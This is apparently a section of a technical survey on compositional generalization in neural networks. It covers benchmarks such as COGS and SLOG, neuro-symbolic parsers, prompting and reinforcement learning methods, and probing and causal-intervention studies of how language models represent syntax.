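SCAN's authors chose by hand what to leave out. In 2020 Daniel Keysers and colleagues at Google proposed a way to calculate how new the combinations in a test are. Their dataset, CFQ, pairs questions such as "Who directed Elysium?" with database queries. They count two kinds of thing in it, "atoms" (roughly, single words and rules) and "compounds" (combinations of them), and compare how often each occurs in training and in the test:

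```
divergence = 1 - sum over k of  p_k^a × q_k^(1-a)

p_k   share of item k in the training set
q_k   share of item k in the test set
a     0.5 for atoms, 0.1 for compounds
```

The result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sets have nothing in common. Suppose that the questions contain only two verbs and two films:

```
                      training    test
directed Elysium         0.5       0
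edited Inception         0.5       0
directed Inception       0         0.5
edited Elysium           0         0.5
```

Each word is equally common in both sets, so the atom divergence is 0. No combination occurs in both, so the compound divergence is 1. If the two test combinations each made up 5% of the training set, and the other two 45% each, the compound divergence would fall to about 0.21. The exponent is deliberately small because whether a combination occurs in training at all matters more than how often it does.

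Keysers and colleagues then searched for divisions of CFQ that kept atom divergence near zero and made compound divergence as large as possible. Networks that got more than 95% right on a random division got less than 20% right on these. Accuracy fell steadily as compound divergence rose.

### English sentences and the notation of their meanings

*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) tests whether networks can translate English sentences into logical forms when the sentences combine known parts in new ways. Most of its 21 kinds of new combination put a known word into a known structure. For example, a network might train on "Emma saw the dog" and "The cat ran", then be tested on "The dog ran". Three kinds require a new structure. In one, phrases like "on the plate" describe only objects in training, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate", but describe subjects in the test, as in "The cake on the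 table burned".

Transformers got 96% to 99% of familiar kinds of sentence right but only 16% to 35% of the new combinations, according to a summary in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (An and Du, 2026). Some of this gap was due to training settings. In 2021 Róbert Csordás and colleagues changed those settings and raised an ordinary transformer's score to 81%. It then got 95% of the cases with words in new positions right, but at most 1% of each of the three kinds with new sentence structures.

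Even the structural failures had a partly trivial cause. COGS numbers the things in a formula by the position of their words, starting from 0:

```
Noah ate the cake on the plate
*cake(x3); *plate(x6); eat.agent(x1, Noah) ∧ eat.theme(x1, x3) ∧ cake.nmod.on(x3, x6)

The cake on the table burned
*cake(x1); *table(x4); cake.nmod.on(x1, x4) ∧ burn.theme(x5, x1)
```

The star stands for "the". Only objects had such phrases in training, so a network had never seen "nmod.on" with a number as low as x1. It could fail for that reason even if it represented the cake's location correctly. In 2023 Zhengxuan Wu, Christopher Manning and Christopher Potts rewrote the formulas in equivalent notations, for example with variable numbers chosen at random. Ordinary networks then began to get some of the structural cases right. The revised test, ReCOGS, was still very hard for the networks, so the notation explains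 only part of the failure.

### A neural tagger and a hand-written algebra

AM-Parser, a neuro-symbolic system from 2018, did much better on new structures, although it wasn't designed for artificial tests. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) adapted AM-Parser to COGS and notes that it was the first parser with high accuracy on all the major collections of sentences paired with graphs of their meanings.

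A neural tagger gives each word a piece of meaning, which may have open slots. Another network predicts which words to link, and how. The rest is a fixed algebra with two operations. Apply fills a slot of one piece with another piece, and Modify attaches a description to a piece. *Compositional Semantic Parsing Across Graphbanks* (2019) uses the sentence "The shy cat wants to eat", for which the steps are, in simplified notation:

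```
pieces from the tagger
shy       shy(m)          slot m: whatever is shy
cat       cat
wants     want(s, o)      slot s: the wanter    slot o: what it wants
eat       eat(s)          slot s: the eater
the, to   nothing

links from the second network
cat → shy      Modify at m
wants → eat    Apply at o
wants → cat    Apply at s

results from the algebra
shy cat                     cat, with shy(cat)
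wants to eat                want(s, eat(s))
The shy cat wants to eat    want(cat, eat(cat)), with shy(cat)
```

When Apply puts eat(s) into the slot o, the two slots called s become one, so "cat" fills both and the formula correctly has the same cat wanting and eating. The networks can choose a wrong piece or link but cannot combine the pieces wrongly. For a longer sentence, the algebra carries out more of the same steps.

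### Seventeen new structures

Only three of the 21 cases in COGS are structural, so the overall score barely reflects how well a model handles structure. Li, Donatelli and colleagues (2023) therefore built *SLOG*, a test with 17 structural cases and 1,000 sentences for each. The 32,755 training examples include relative clauses on objects ("Noah saw the cat that froze") and simple questions ("What did Emma see?"), but not the structures in the table. The training examples have up to two levels of nesting, or exactly four, so three levels and five or more are new.

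They compared AM-Parser with two pretrained transformers that they trained further on the task: a small version of Google's T5 and the seven-billion-weight version of Meta's first LLaMA. Two formulas counted as the same if they differed only in the order of their conditions or the numbering of their variables. Under strict matching, T5 would have scored 23.4% overall instead of 40.6%, another sign of how much the notation affects scores.

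| New in the test | AM-Parser | T5 | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases, 3 deep | 100 | 93.1 | 98.9 |
| Prepositional phrases, 5 to 12 deep | 100 | 16.6 | 20.6 |
| "That" clauses, 3 deep | 100 | 60.9 | 98.1 |
| "That" clauses, 5 to 12 deep | 100 | 5.3 | 12.1 |
| Center embedding, 3 deep | 100 | 64.1 | 50.7 |
| Center embedding, 5 to 12 deep | 99.5 | 0 | 0 |
| The cake on the table burned | 57.6 | 0.8 | 28.9 |
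| Max gave a fish to a cat on a table | 90.4 | 53.8 | 71.2 |
| The cat that froze smiled | 55.8 | 0.2 | 29.5 |
| Max gave a fish to a cat that ran | 74.4 | 36.6 | 55.0 |
| Noah saw the cat that Emma gave a cake to | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Who did Noah give the cake to? | 41.4 | 0.4 | 73.5 |
| Who wanted to sleep? | 99.8 | 98.1 | 93.3 |
| Who was helped by Emma? | 100 | 100 | 15.3 |
| What did Emma give to the cat? | 29.4 | 98.5 | 8.6 |
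| What did the cat on a table see? | 55.6 | 36.8 | 20.8 |
| What did Emma say that the cat found? | 0 | 24.9 | 3.0 |
| Average | 70.8 | 40.6 | 40.1 |

Center embedding puts one clause in the middle of another, as in "Eva saw the mouse that the cat that the dog chased held". Deep nesting produces long formulas, and the transformers got no sentence right when its formula was longer than any in training. But length wasn't the only problem. Among deeply nested sentences whose formulas were no longer than those in training, LLaMA got 46% right for prepositional phrases, 40% for "that" clauses and none for center embedding, while AM-Parser got them all right.

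AM-Parser's advantage is clearest here but least useful in practice, because people rarely nest clauses in this way more than two deep. The errors with modified subjects are more worrying. Given "A cat on the mat froze", the transformers often produced a meaning in which the mat froze, because "mat" is next to the verb.

AM-Parser failed in other ways, which Li and colleagues could trace to its design:

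- In "What did Ava say that the cat saw?", the link from "saw" to "what" has to cross "say". The version they used allows only trees without crossing links, so it failed every time. Other versions allow them.
- For "What did Emma sell to Liam?", it sometimes produced a formula in which somebody sells Emma to Liam. The correct formula needs a piece of meaning that is rare in training. Accuracy on such questions ranged from 0% to 80%, depending on the random starting point.
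- For "Ella cooked the servant that Emma gave a tool to", all the systems tended to follow the pattern of the clauses they had seen in training, so that Emma gives the servant to the tool.

The hand-written algebra guarantees that known pieces combine correctly at any depth, but it doesn't help if the tagger fails to supply the right piece or the parser can't draw the link the sentence requires.

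### Learning the combination rules

Wei's *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (April 2026) replaced the algebra with a small network that learns how to combine categories. BERT, an older Google transformer, first gives each content word a vector, which the system reduces to one of 32 codes. The codes then go through up to 60 rounds of updates. In each round, the same learned rule updates every position based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. At the end, the system reads off a CCG category for each position, with empty positions for words that have merged into a larger phrase.

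The system averaged 67.3%, slightly below AM-Parser, and scored 99% or more on 11 of the 17 cases. Despite the paper's title, it relied partly on hand-written rules. Fixed rules derived the categories from the correct formulas, and a CKY parser with hand-written merging rules produced the sequences that the network learned to imitate.

Its failures were unusually consistent. It scored 41.4% on questions with modified phrases, a figure that combines six patterns where it got every sentence right and four where it got every sentence wrong. It handled questions like "Who cleaned a cake beside a car?", where the verb has the same category as in "Emma cleaned a cake beside a car", with a subject before it and an object after it. It failed on questions like "What did a mouse award to a girl?", because the object has moved to the front and the verb needs a category with one fewer slot. The other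 failures involved modifiers on subjects, and it scored 0% on prepositional phrases in that position.

The 32 codes probably explain much of this all-or-nothing behaviour. Two sentences with the same codes are indistinguishable to the rest of the system, so they must succeed or fail together.

Wei explains this division differently, arguing that training never showed a verb with a missing object because it contained no relative clauses or questions. But the SLOG training set contains both, including "What did Emma see?". The claim about modifiers on subjects is better supported, since in training modifiers occurred only on objects or standing alone.

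Wei's next system succeeded with the same training examples and the same version of BERT. *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (Wei, 2026) returned to hand-written rules, using 37 of them to combine 26 categories. Unlike AM-Parser's two operations, these rules distinguish left from right. "On the table" combines with a noun phrase on its left, whether that phrase is a subject or an object. The new system got 92.8% right on prepositional phrases attached to subjects and 96.3% on questions like "What did Emma give to the cat?", while the learned rules had scored zero on both.

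| Average over cases | AM-Parser | Learned rules, April | Directed rules, July | Directed rules, larger encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nesting (6 cases) | 99.9 | 100 | 68.0 | 90.5 |
| Modifiers in new positions (4) | 69.6 | 51.2 | 82.7 | 85.4 |
| "...that Emma gave a cake to" (1) | 0 | 100 | 96.9 | 97.8 |
| Questions (6) | 54.4 | 40.0 | 75.6 | 93.3 |
| All 17 | 70.8 | 67.3 | 75.9 | 90.7 |

The lead of 75.9 over 70.8 is small, given that scores varied by about six points between runs. The last column is more impressive, but the comparison with AM-Parser is uneven because nobody has tried AM-Parser with the same encoder, DeBERTa. DeBERTa was also the best of nine encoders, and two other large ones did worse than BERT. Wei also chose the categories with SLOG's structures in mind, including two specifically to distinguish a recipient from the thing received. The result shows how well a good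 tagger can do with a suitable grammar, but somebody still has to supply the grammar.

### Practice at recombining

Another way to give a network a preference for rules is to train it on many small languages instead of one. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported an experiment of this kind in *Nature*. They first tested 25 people on an invented language. The examples were of this sort:

```
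dax                RED
lug                BLUE
wif                GREEN
zup                YELLOW
dax fep            RED RED RED
lug blicket wif    BLUE GREEN BLUE
```

From these, a reader can work out that "zup fep" means YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW, even though "zup" has appeared only on its own, like "jump" in SCAN. About 81% of people's answers followed the rules. Lake and Baroni trained a transformer on a long series of such puzzles, changing the words' meanings each time so that memorizing what "dax" meant in an earlier puzzle didn't help. About 82% of its answers followed the rules. It also made some of the same mistakes as people, but this is weaker evidence because its training had included typical human mistakes.

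The same method reduced errors to below 1% on SCAN's "jump" test and on the COGS cases with known words in new positions. This is strong evidence against the claim that a network needs built-in symbols to be systematic. But the network had learned only the kind of recombination it had practised, and it still failed completely on longer SCAN sequences and on all three structural cases in COGS.

*Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* (2024) trained T5 to make artificial changes to the grammatical structure of English sentences before training it on the actual task. On deep center embedding in SLOG, two versions of this method scored 8 and 14 points higher than ordinary T5. These gains are modest and were obtained with a simpler notation for the formulas.

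### Splitting the sentence first

Prompting can provide similar help without further training. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google gave a language model 14 worked examples that showed how to break a SCAN command into smaller ones and build up the answer. For "jump around left twice", the model first works out "jump around left" and then repeats the result. Accuracy on the longer sequences was 99.7%, compared with 16% for a prompt that only asked for step-by-step reasoning. Later that year Andrew Drozdov and colleagues extended the method to real syntax and reported 95% accuracy on the hard divisions of CFQ and 99% on COGS.

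These results are far better than fine-tuning had achieved. But the worked examples contained a good deal of grammatical knowledge, because people had decided how to divide sentences into parts. The COGS result also used the simpler notation, which Li and colleagues criticize because it gives "A cat wanted to sleep" the same formula as a sentence in which the cat wants a different cat to sleep.

Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, changed the training signal instead. Ordinary fine-tuning corrects a model one token at a time. In their method, the model writes eight complete answers to each question and receives a reward for each. The training signal for an answer depends on how it compares with the other seven:

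```
advantage = (reward - average reward) / standard deviation

2 of 8 answers correct:   average = 0.25    standard deviation = 0.43

correct answer   (1 - 0.25) / 0.43  =   1.7    becomes more likely
wrong answer     (0 - 0.25) / 0.43  =  -0.6    becomes less likely
```

They compared a reward for exactly correct answers with one that also gave partial credit for the right parts and the right structure. The results for Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights were:

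| Test | Fine-tuning | Reward for exact answers | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer sequences | 11.9 | 18.5 | 23.4 |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.0 | 71.5 | 70.7 |
| COGS | 81.1 | 83.9 | 82.9 |
| GeoQuery, new query patterns | 50.4 | 52.5 | 52.1 |
| CFQ, average of three hard divisions | 81.1 | 83.1 | 83.9 |

Most of the gains are two or three points. The largest, on longer SCAN sequences, nearly disappeared when the models had ten attempts at each command. The fine-tuned model then reached 23.8%, and the others reached 23.8% and 24.4%. Reinforcement learning had mainly taught the model to give first an answer it could already produce. The table also shows that progress has been uneven. Fine-tuned models now get about 80% on the CFQ divisions where the networks of 2020 did poorly, but on longer SCAN sequences this model did no better than a small recurrent network from 2017.

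### Leaving the recombination to a program

In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (November 2026), Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab studied recombination in scaffolds, the software that surrounds a language model and controls what text it receives. The scaffold that did best keeps a long text outside the model, as a variable in a programming environment. The model writes code that cuts up the text, sends the pieces to fresh copies of a language model and combines their replies.

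Suppose the task is to count how many of several thousand short questions ask about a place. The code can send them out in small batches for labelling and then count the relevant labels. With ten times as many questions, it makes ten times as many calls, but each call looks just like the ones in training.

Zhang and colleagues trained a 30-billion-weight model with reinforcement learning on short tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. With this scaffold, scores on the short and long versions rose together. Without a scaffold, the model often did better on the short tasks in training but improved less on the long ones. Skills also carried over between subjects, such as from sorting questions by type to detecting spam.

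These tasks involve long documents rather than sentence structure, so they don't show that a model with a scaffold would do well on SLOG. But much as in AM-Parser, the network handles small familiar pieces and a program combines the results by exact rules. Unlike in AM-Parser, the model writes the program itself.

### Testing models that have read almost everything

Nobody seems to have published SLOG scores for the leading models of 2026. The T5 and LLaMA results come from much smaller models of an earlier generation, so they can't show how the leading models would perform. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, also point out that a large language model's original training data may have included the supposedly new combinations in such tests. A good score could then reflect memorization.

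Schmidt, Schubert and Cimiano (2025), in *CompoST*, tested language models of various sizes on translating questions about a public database. A model might see translations of "Who is the spouse of Michelle Obama and parent of Malia Obama?" and "Who is the spouse of the child of Marian Shields Robinson?", and then have to translate a question that joins the two, asking who is both married to Robinson's child and a parent of Malia Obama. F1 was 0.45 when the examples included pieces with up to three quarters of the links in the full question, 0.26 with up to half and 0.09 with up to a quarter. Even with all the necessary pieces in the prompt, F1 never exceeded 0.57. The scores date from 2025, and memorization of the test can't explain why they are so low.

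Xu and colleagues avoided the problem of memory by showing the model every combination and asking it to write the rule as a program. In their task, each of 16 possible four-letter strings determines a four-by-four grid of dots and stars, with each letter controlling four cells. A program that treats each letter separately scores 100, and one that only lists the 16 answers scores 0.

When each letter controlled one row, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 95.7 and Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 92.9. When each letter controlled one column, an equally simple rule, they scored 27.3 and 30.4. When the four cells were scattered at random, o3-mini scored 0.7 because it listed nearly all the cases instead of finding the rule. Its programs gave almost no wrong answers, so a test of answers alone would have missed this failure. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones have replaced them.

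## Grammatical structure found inside trained networks, 2016 to 2026

A system's answers may not show how it reached them, so researchers have also looked for grammar in the vectors of networks trained only on text. This work grew out of a behavioural test. In 2016 Tal Linzen, Emmanuel Dupoux and Yoav Goldberg tested whether LSTMs could predict the right form of the verb in sentences from Wikipedia. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. An LSTM trained to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural was wrong less than 1% of the time, but most sentences contain no misleading noun. With four such nouns between subject and verb, the error rate rose to about 18%. An LSTM trained only to predict the next word did much worse, and Linzen and colleagues concluded that predicting words was not enough to learn agreement.

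That conclusion did not last, because the larger LSTMs that Kuncoro tested in 2018 learned agreement from words alone. In the same year Kristina Gulordava and colleagues found that such networks can get agreement right without relying on meaning. They replaced the words of real sentences with random ones of the same grammatical category, which produced nonsense like "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Their LSTMs still usually chose the right form in Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian. But a network could pass many agreement tests by making the verb agree with the first noun, so good predictions don't prove that it has identified the sentence's structure.

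### Reading a tree from vectors

In 2019 John Hewitt and Christopher Manning at Stanford looked for whole trees inside language models. They used dependency trees. In "The dog chased the cat", "dog" and "cat" are two links apart, because both link to "chased", and the two copies of "the", which link to their nouns, are four links apart. Hewitt and Manning asked whether distances between a model's word vectors match these counts. Their structural probe calculates the distance between words i and j like this:

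```
distance(i, j) = || B × (h_i - h_j) ||²

h_i        the model's vector for word i
B          a table of weights
|| x ||²   the sum of the squares of the numbers in x
```

Training adjusts only B, on sentences with known trees, until the distances come as close as possible to the numbers of links. The language model itself stays the same. If the match were perfect, the vectors might look like this after multiplication by B:

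```
chased       (0, 0, 0, 0)
dog          (1, 0, 0, 0)
the (dog)    (1, 1, 0, 0)
cat          (0, 0, 1, 0)
the (cat)    (0, 0, 1, 1)

dog to chased             1                 1 link
dog to cat                1 + 1             2 links
the (dog) to the (cat)    1 + 1 + 1 + 1     4 links
```

Each link has its own direction here, so the squared lengths of the links add up along the path from one word to another. Without squaring, the distance between the two copies of "the" would be 2, as if they were only two links apart.

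To read off the tree, a program joins the closest pair of words, then the next closest, and so on, skipping any pair that is already connected through other words. In the example, the four pairs at distance 1 make up the whole tree. These distances don't show which word in a pair depends on the other, so a second probe estimates how far each word is from the top of the tree.

The probe found about 82% of the links in the Penn Treebank test when it used vectors from a middle layer of the large version of BERT, compared with about 49% for linking each word to the next one. But it still found about 60% with vectors from a network whose recurrent layers had random weights, so part of its success did not come from grammar learned in those layers.

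### What probes leave open

A probe trains on thousands of correct trees or labels, so it may learn the structure from them rather than from the network. Later in 2019, Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to measure this. They gave each word an arbitrary label, so that "dog" might always be category 17 and "cat" always category 4. No language model could have learned these labels from text, so a probe that predicts them must have memorized them. In one comparison, a simple linear probe and a probe with an extra layer both identified about 97% of parts of speech correctly. On the arbitrary labels, the linear probe scored about 71% and the other about 93%. Because the linear probe memorized less, its success on real grammar is better evidence about the network.

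Even then, the network might contain the information without using it. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, found a sign of this when they reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformers, published up to July 2025. Models' median score on BLiMP is above 85% for every kind of agreement, but below 75% for quantifiers and for words like "ever" that need something like a negation. Yet probes recover about as much information on grammar that models handle badly as on grammar they handle well.

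Overall, the review's findings still favour the networks. Among 147 studies that used probes, 85% recovered syntactic information, usually most easily from the middle layers, and 79% of 140 studies of internal mechanisms found clear evidence of syntactic knowledge. Models that do well on one part of BLiMP also tend to do well on the others, which suggests a general ability. Some of this agreement may come from journals preferring positive results. The evidence is also narrow, since 69% of the articles covered only English and 58% of the individual results came from BERT and its variants. Only 19% of the studies changed anything inside a network to test the effect.

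### An agreement circuit

Such changes are called causal interventions. In the simplest kind, activation patching, researchers run a model on "The key to the cabinet" and on "The keys to the cabinet". They then copy the values of one component from the plural run into the singular run. If "are" becomes more likely as the next word, that component carries information about grammatical number that the model uses.

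Distributed alignment search makes a smaller change. It learns a direction, a, along which the two runs differ in the relevant way, and replaces only the part of the vector that lies in that direction. With invented numbers:

```
direction       a = (0.6, 0.8)
singular run    (3, 1)    along a:  3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8  =  2.6
plural run      (1, 5)    along a:  1 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8  =  4.6

edited vector   (3, 1) + (4.6 - 2.6) × (0.6, 0.8)  =  (4.2, 2.6)
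```

The edited vector has the plural value along a and otherwise stays as it was in the singular run.

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, traced agreement through the training of eleven Pythia models, whose developers had published copies saved at many stages. The largest had one billion weights. They measured the gap between the log probabilities of the singular and plural verb. In the finished large model, this gap averaged 3.48 after a singular subject, which means odds of about 32 to 1 for the right verb, and -3.48 after a plural one. They then looked for a circuit, a small set of components that carries out the task. The best one they found consisted of a single attention head and 18 neurons, the individual units between attention layers. They tested it in two ways:

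```
Is it necessary?     Replace its values with their averages.
                     The gap falls from 3.48 to 0.76.
                     (3.48 - 0.76) / 3.48  =  78% of the effect

Is it sufficient?    Copy its values from the plural sentence.
                     The gap falls from 3.48 to -2.29.
                     (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48)  =  83% of the effect
```

Ten of the neurons are active at the subject and respond strongly to plural nouns. The attention head carries this information to the position just before the verb, almost entirely along one direction. There, the other eight neurons adjust the probabilities of the verb forms, although some make the wrong form more likely.

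The model was good at agreement long before it relied on this circuit. After 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, it got 99% of the sentence pairs right, using two other attention heads and many more neurons. By about step 18,000 it had switched to the new head. Accuracy changed little, ending slightly lower at 94.8%, so a test of behaviour alone would have missed the reorganization. In most of the smaller models, the number of neurons needed also fell after the models had learned agreement. It later jumped in two smaller models that had gone through sudden setbacks in training.

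The circuit also controlled agreement in sentences with relative clauses and in 80 sentences from Wikipedia, but it failed when the researchers added an adverb. They chose some of the neurons by hand, and other components carry part of the signal. In the sentences they constructed, the subject was always the first noun, so the circuit explains how grammatical number gets from the subject to the verb better than how the model identifies the subject.

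### One mechanism for several constructions

Grammars usually describe several constructions with one rule. Linguists have long argued that "What did she see?", "It was the cat that the dog chased" and "The cat, the dog chased" all contain the same kind of link, a filler-gap dependency. A word or phrase at the front (the filler) belongs to an empty position later in the sentence (the gap). "The man knows who the teacher liked" is complete because "who" is the object of "liked", but "The man knows that the teacher liked" still needs an object, such as "her".

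In 2025 Sasha Boguraev, Christopher Potts and Kyle Mahowald used distributed alignment search on seven such constructions in a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (Desai and Nair, 2026) reports that they found directions learned from one construction often worked in another. Kumon and Yanaka (2026) raised a doubt about the method in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, because its results changed considerably when they trained it on one set of words and tested it on sentences with different words. The results of patching, which needs no training, stayed much the same.

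Patching nevertheless supported the earlier conclusion. In the Pythia model with one billion weights, the same few attention heads in the middle layers passed on information about the filler in all seven constructions. When Kumon and Yanaka multiplied the output of three of these heads by up to 1.5, the model's accuracy rose on most of the BLiMP filler-gap tests where it could still improve. The model also got better at agreement across intervening nouns and at center embedding, so these heads probably help with sentence structure more generally.

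The result was different for "any" and "ever". Conditionals, questions, negation and "only" can all license these words, but Kumon and Yanaka found no mechanism shared across eight such constructions. They suggest that for these words the model has to combine structure with meaning in ways that differ between constructions. If so, the model handles some parts of English with something like a general rule and others with separate mechanisms.

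Desai and Nair asked how much text a network needs to develop the shared filler-gap mechanism. They trained a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 on about 100 million words, roughly what an English-speaking child has heard by age twelve. By the end of training, directions learned from questions worked on sentences like "The cat, the dog chased", and directions learned from those sentences worked on questions, though both worked less well than within one construction. After 10 million words the effects were weak, whereas children show some sensitivity to these dependencies at about 18 months. Desai and Nair conclude that children need inductive biases specific to language. But they tested only one small model, which had no access to speech or surroundings, and they used a method that Kumon and Yanaka found unreliable with new words.

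### The same mechanism in several languages

Multilingual models offer another test of whether mechanisms are abstract, because the words change along with the sentences. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues studied four models and fifteen languages in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026). For instance, they learned a direction for singular and plural in English and used it to edit a model's vectors for an Italian or Bulgarian sentence. They did the same for the gender of pronouns and for filler-gap dependencies.

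The edits often worked across languages. As a control, the researchers checked whether the same edits affected the choice between unrelated and ungrammatical continuations, such as "dog" and "run" after "The man beside the car". The effects across languages were clearly larger than in the control, and they were stronger between languages with more similar grammars. The amount of training text in each language explained little of the pattern.

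This is evidence against a separate agreement mechanism for each language. The evidence that similar grammar causes the sharing is weaker, because languages with similar grammars also tend to share related words and pieces of words. Only seven languages, all Indo-European, appeared in all three experiments.

### Replacing vectors with a formula

Each of these studies isolates one grammatical feature and leaves most of the vector unexplained. McCoy and colleagues tried to replace the vectors completely. They used Smolensky's tensor products, which bind each word or other element (a filler, in a different sense from the one above) to a vector for its position (a role) and add up the results:

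```
encoding = W × (filler_1 ⊗ role_1  +  filler_2 ⊗ role_2  +  ...)  +  b
```

W and b stretch, rotate and shift the sum, since a network has no reason to arrange its numbers in the order that Smolensky's formula would. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a set of roles, such as "first letter" and "second letter".
2. Run the trained network on many inputs and record its vectors.
3. Adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the formula's results are as close as possible to the recorded vectors.
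4. On new inputs, put the formula's vectors in place of the network's own and let the rest of the network continue. Count how often the complete output is right.

The method can easily fail, because the formula is very restrictive. With roles counted from the left, the encodings of the letter lists QMZ, QS, VS and VMZ must satisfy this equation:

```
QMZ - QS + VS = VMZ
```

The first-place Q and the second-place S cancel out, leaving V, M and Z in their places. A network that stored each list as a vector unrelated to the others could still do its task, but no W and b would make such a formula fit its vectors.

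McCoy and colleagues began with small networks that copied lists of one to six letters, reversed them, or took letters alternately from the two ends, so that QMZVR became QRMVZ. They trained four kinds of network on each task, with ten copies of each. For every network they tried five sets of roles:

```
letter                   Q           M           Z           C

from the left            1st         2nd         3rd         4th
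from the right           4th         3rd         2nd         1st
from both ends           1st, 4th    2nd, 3rd    3rd, 2nd    4th, 1st
by neighbours            #_M         Q_Z         M_C         Z_#
no order                 same        same        same        same
```

Roles counted from both ends worked in all twelve combinations of network and task. The lowest average accuracy was 0.973, and the other eleven were above 0.99. Roles based on neighbouring letters, much like the triples in the past-tense network of 1986, always did worse. There were 729 of these roles, compared with 21 counted from both ends, so having more roles doesn't guarantee a better fit. Roles that ignored order failed on these tasks but worked fairly well for networks trained to put letters in alphabetical order, where the original order doesn't matter.

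### Sentences stored at the full stop

Language models produce a vector for every token in every layer, so it's not obvious where a sentence is stored. The full stop is a plausible place, because it's the first token that can draw on all of the words. McCoy and colleagues took the vectors for full stops from seven language models with between about 1.5 and 27 billion weights, including Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS, and trained a separate network to reconstruct each sentence from its full stop's vector alone. The network reconstructed sentences like "The spy helped the poet" every time. For longer sentences with relative clauses, passives and conjunctions, it usually reconstructed more than half of them exactly.

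They then gave this decoder the formula's vectors instead. For the simple sentences, the roles subject, verb and object gave perfect results. For the complex sentences, they compared each word's position, counted from both ends, with its syntactic role, such as "adjective of the subject". Position fitted clearly better in all seven models. The decoder had learned to write words in order, which might have favoured position, so the researchers trained new decoders to write parse trees, and position still fitted better. The vector at the full stop seems closer to a numbered list of words than to a tree.

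The decoder did better with the formula's vectors than with the real ones it had trained on. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, its accuracy rose from 0.71 to 0.96. McCoy and colleagues infer that the model's own vectors follow the formula with some noise, which the formula removes. This is plausible, but the formula also has the advantage of starting from the correct words and positions, so it includes any words the language model has lost.

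### Moving "clever"

The decoder was a new network, so its success doesn't show that the language models themselves use this structure. To test that, McCoy and colleagues ran GPT-OSS on six tasks. The examples here are simplified:

| Task | Input | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 7 + -6 * 3 | -11 |
| Logic | No polite agents are painters. All gamblers are painters. | No gamblers are polite agents. |
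| Running code | Put Q in front of the list S, M, V | Q, S, M, V |
| Passive | The spy helped the poet. | The poet was helped by the spy. |
| Present tense | The detective who advised the astronauts helped the poet. | The detective who advises the astronauts helps the poet. |
| Question | The professor who the painter will encourage would visit the musician. | Would the professor who the painter will encourage visit the musician? |

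This time they replaced the vectors for all the parts of the input that varied, in all 25 layers, and let GPT-OSS write the answer itself. The best roles were specific to the task and described each earlier token in relation to the current one. For example, the vector for "poet" contained "spy" in the role "subject noun, seen from the object noun". With these roles, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the model's normal performance on every task. Syntactic roles did slightly better than word positions on the three language tasks, which they had not done at the full stop.

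Because the formula is a sum, the researchers could also change one part of it. Suppose the input is "The clever doctor helped the lawyer". Subtracting "clever" as an adjective of the subject and adding "clever" as an adjective of the object should make the model behave as if it had read "The doctor helped the clever lawyer":

```
new vector = old vector
             - W × (clever ⊗ adjective of the subject)
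             + W × (clever ⊗ adjective of the object)
```

The full edit does this in every vector that should contain "clever", with roles suited to each token. Across 31 kinds of edit on the six tasks, GPT-OSS gave the intended answer 90.3% of the time on average. In the present-tense task, where words moved from the object to the subject, the figure was 98.0% for adjectives and 95.8% for whole relative clauses, even though moving a clause also required a verb to change from singular to plural. Editing only a word's own vectors was usually enough to replace it with another word, but worked much less well for moving it. Information about structure is apparently spread over the later tokens.

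An edit like this might only move "clever" from one numbered position to another. McCoy and colleagues checked with pairs of sentences such as these, where "popular" moves from fifth to eighth place in both:

```
The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.
The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian.

The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.
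The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian.
```

With prepositional phrases like these, the edit for the first pair almost never worked on the second, although it would have if only position mattered. The separation was weaker with relative clauses, and in one condition the wrong edits worked 39% and 61% of the time. The model's vectors for these tasks therefore reflect sentence structure, but position probably still plays some part.

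The formula might fit even if a network had separate, unrelated vectors for "scientist as subject" and "scientist as object". To test the binding itself, the researchers left some pairs out when they fitted the formula, for example by never including "scientist" as a subject, and then tested it on sentences with the missing pairs. In nearly all cases it did much better than it could have done if the pairs were unrelated, though arithmetic in GPT-OSS was one exception. For the full-stop vectors, this success depended on a penalty that kept the formula's vectors simple. In the tuning runs, accuracy was between 0.86 and 0.90 with the penalty and 0.00 without it.

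This systematic storage seems to conflict with the failures on COGS, where networks often couldn't use a known word in a new position. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop orderly vectors only for combinations in its training data. Their own test can't show how the network would handle a new combination, because it had already seen the missing pairs, which were new only to the formula.

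### Symbols, networks or both

These results count against the view that successful networks have made symbols unnecessary. GPT-OSS has no built-in subjects or objects, yet a formula with roles for them predicts how edits will change its behaviour. The edits also weaken Fodor and McLaughlin's claim that the parts of a tensor product are imaginary and can't cause anything, since subtracting one part and adding another has the predicted effect. But the structure developed during training, so the findings also weaken the case for adding parse trees by hand.

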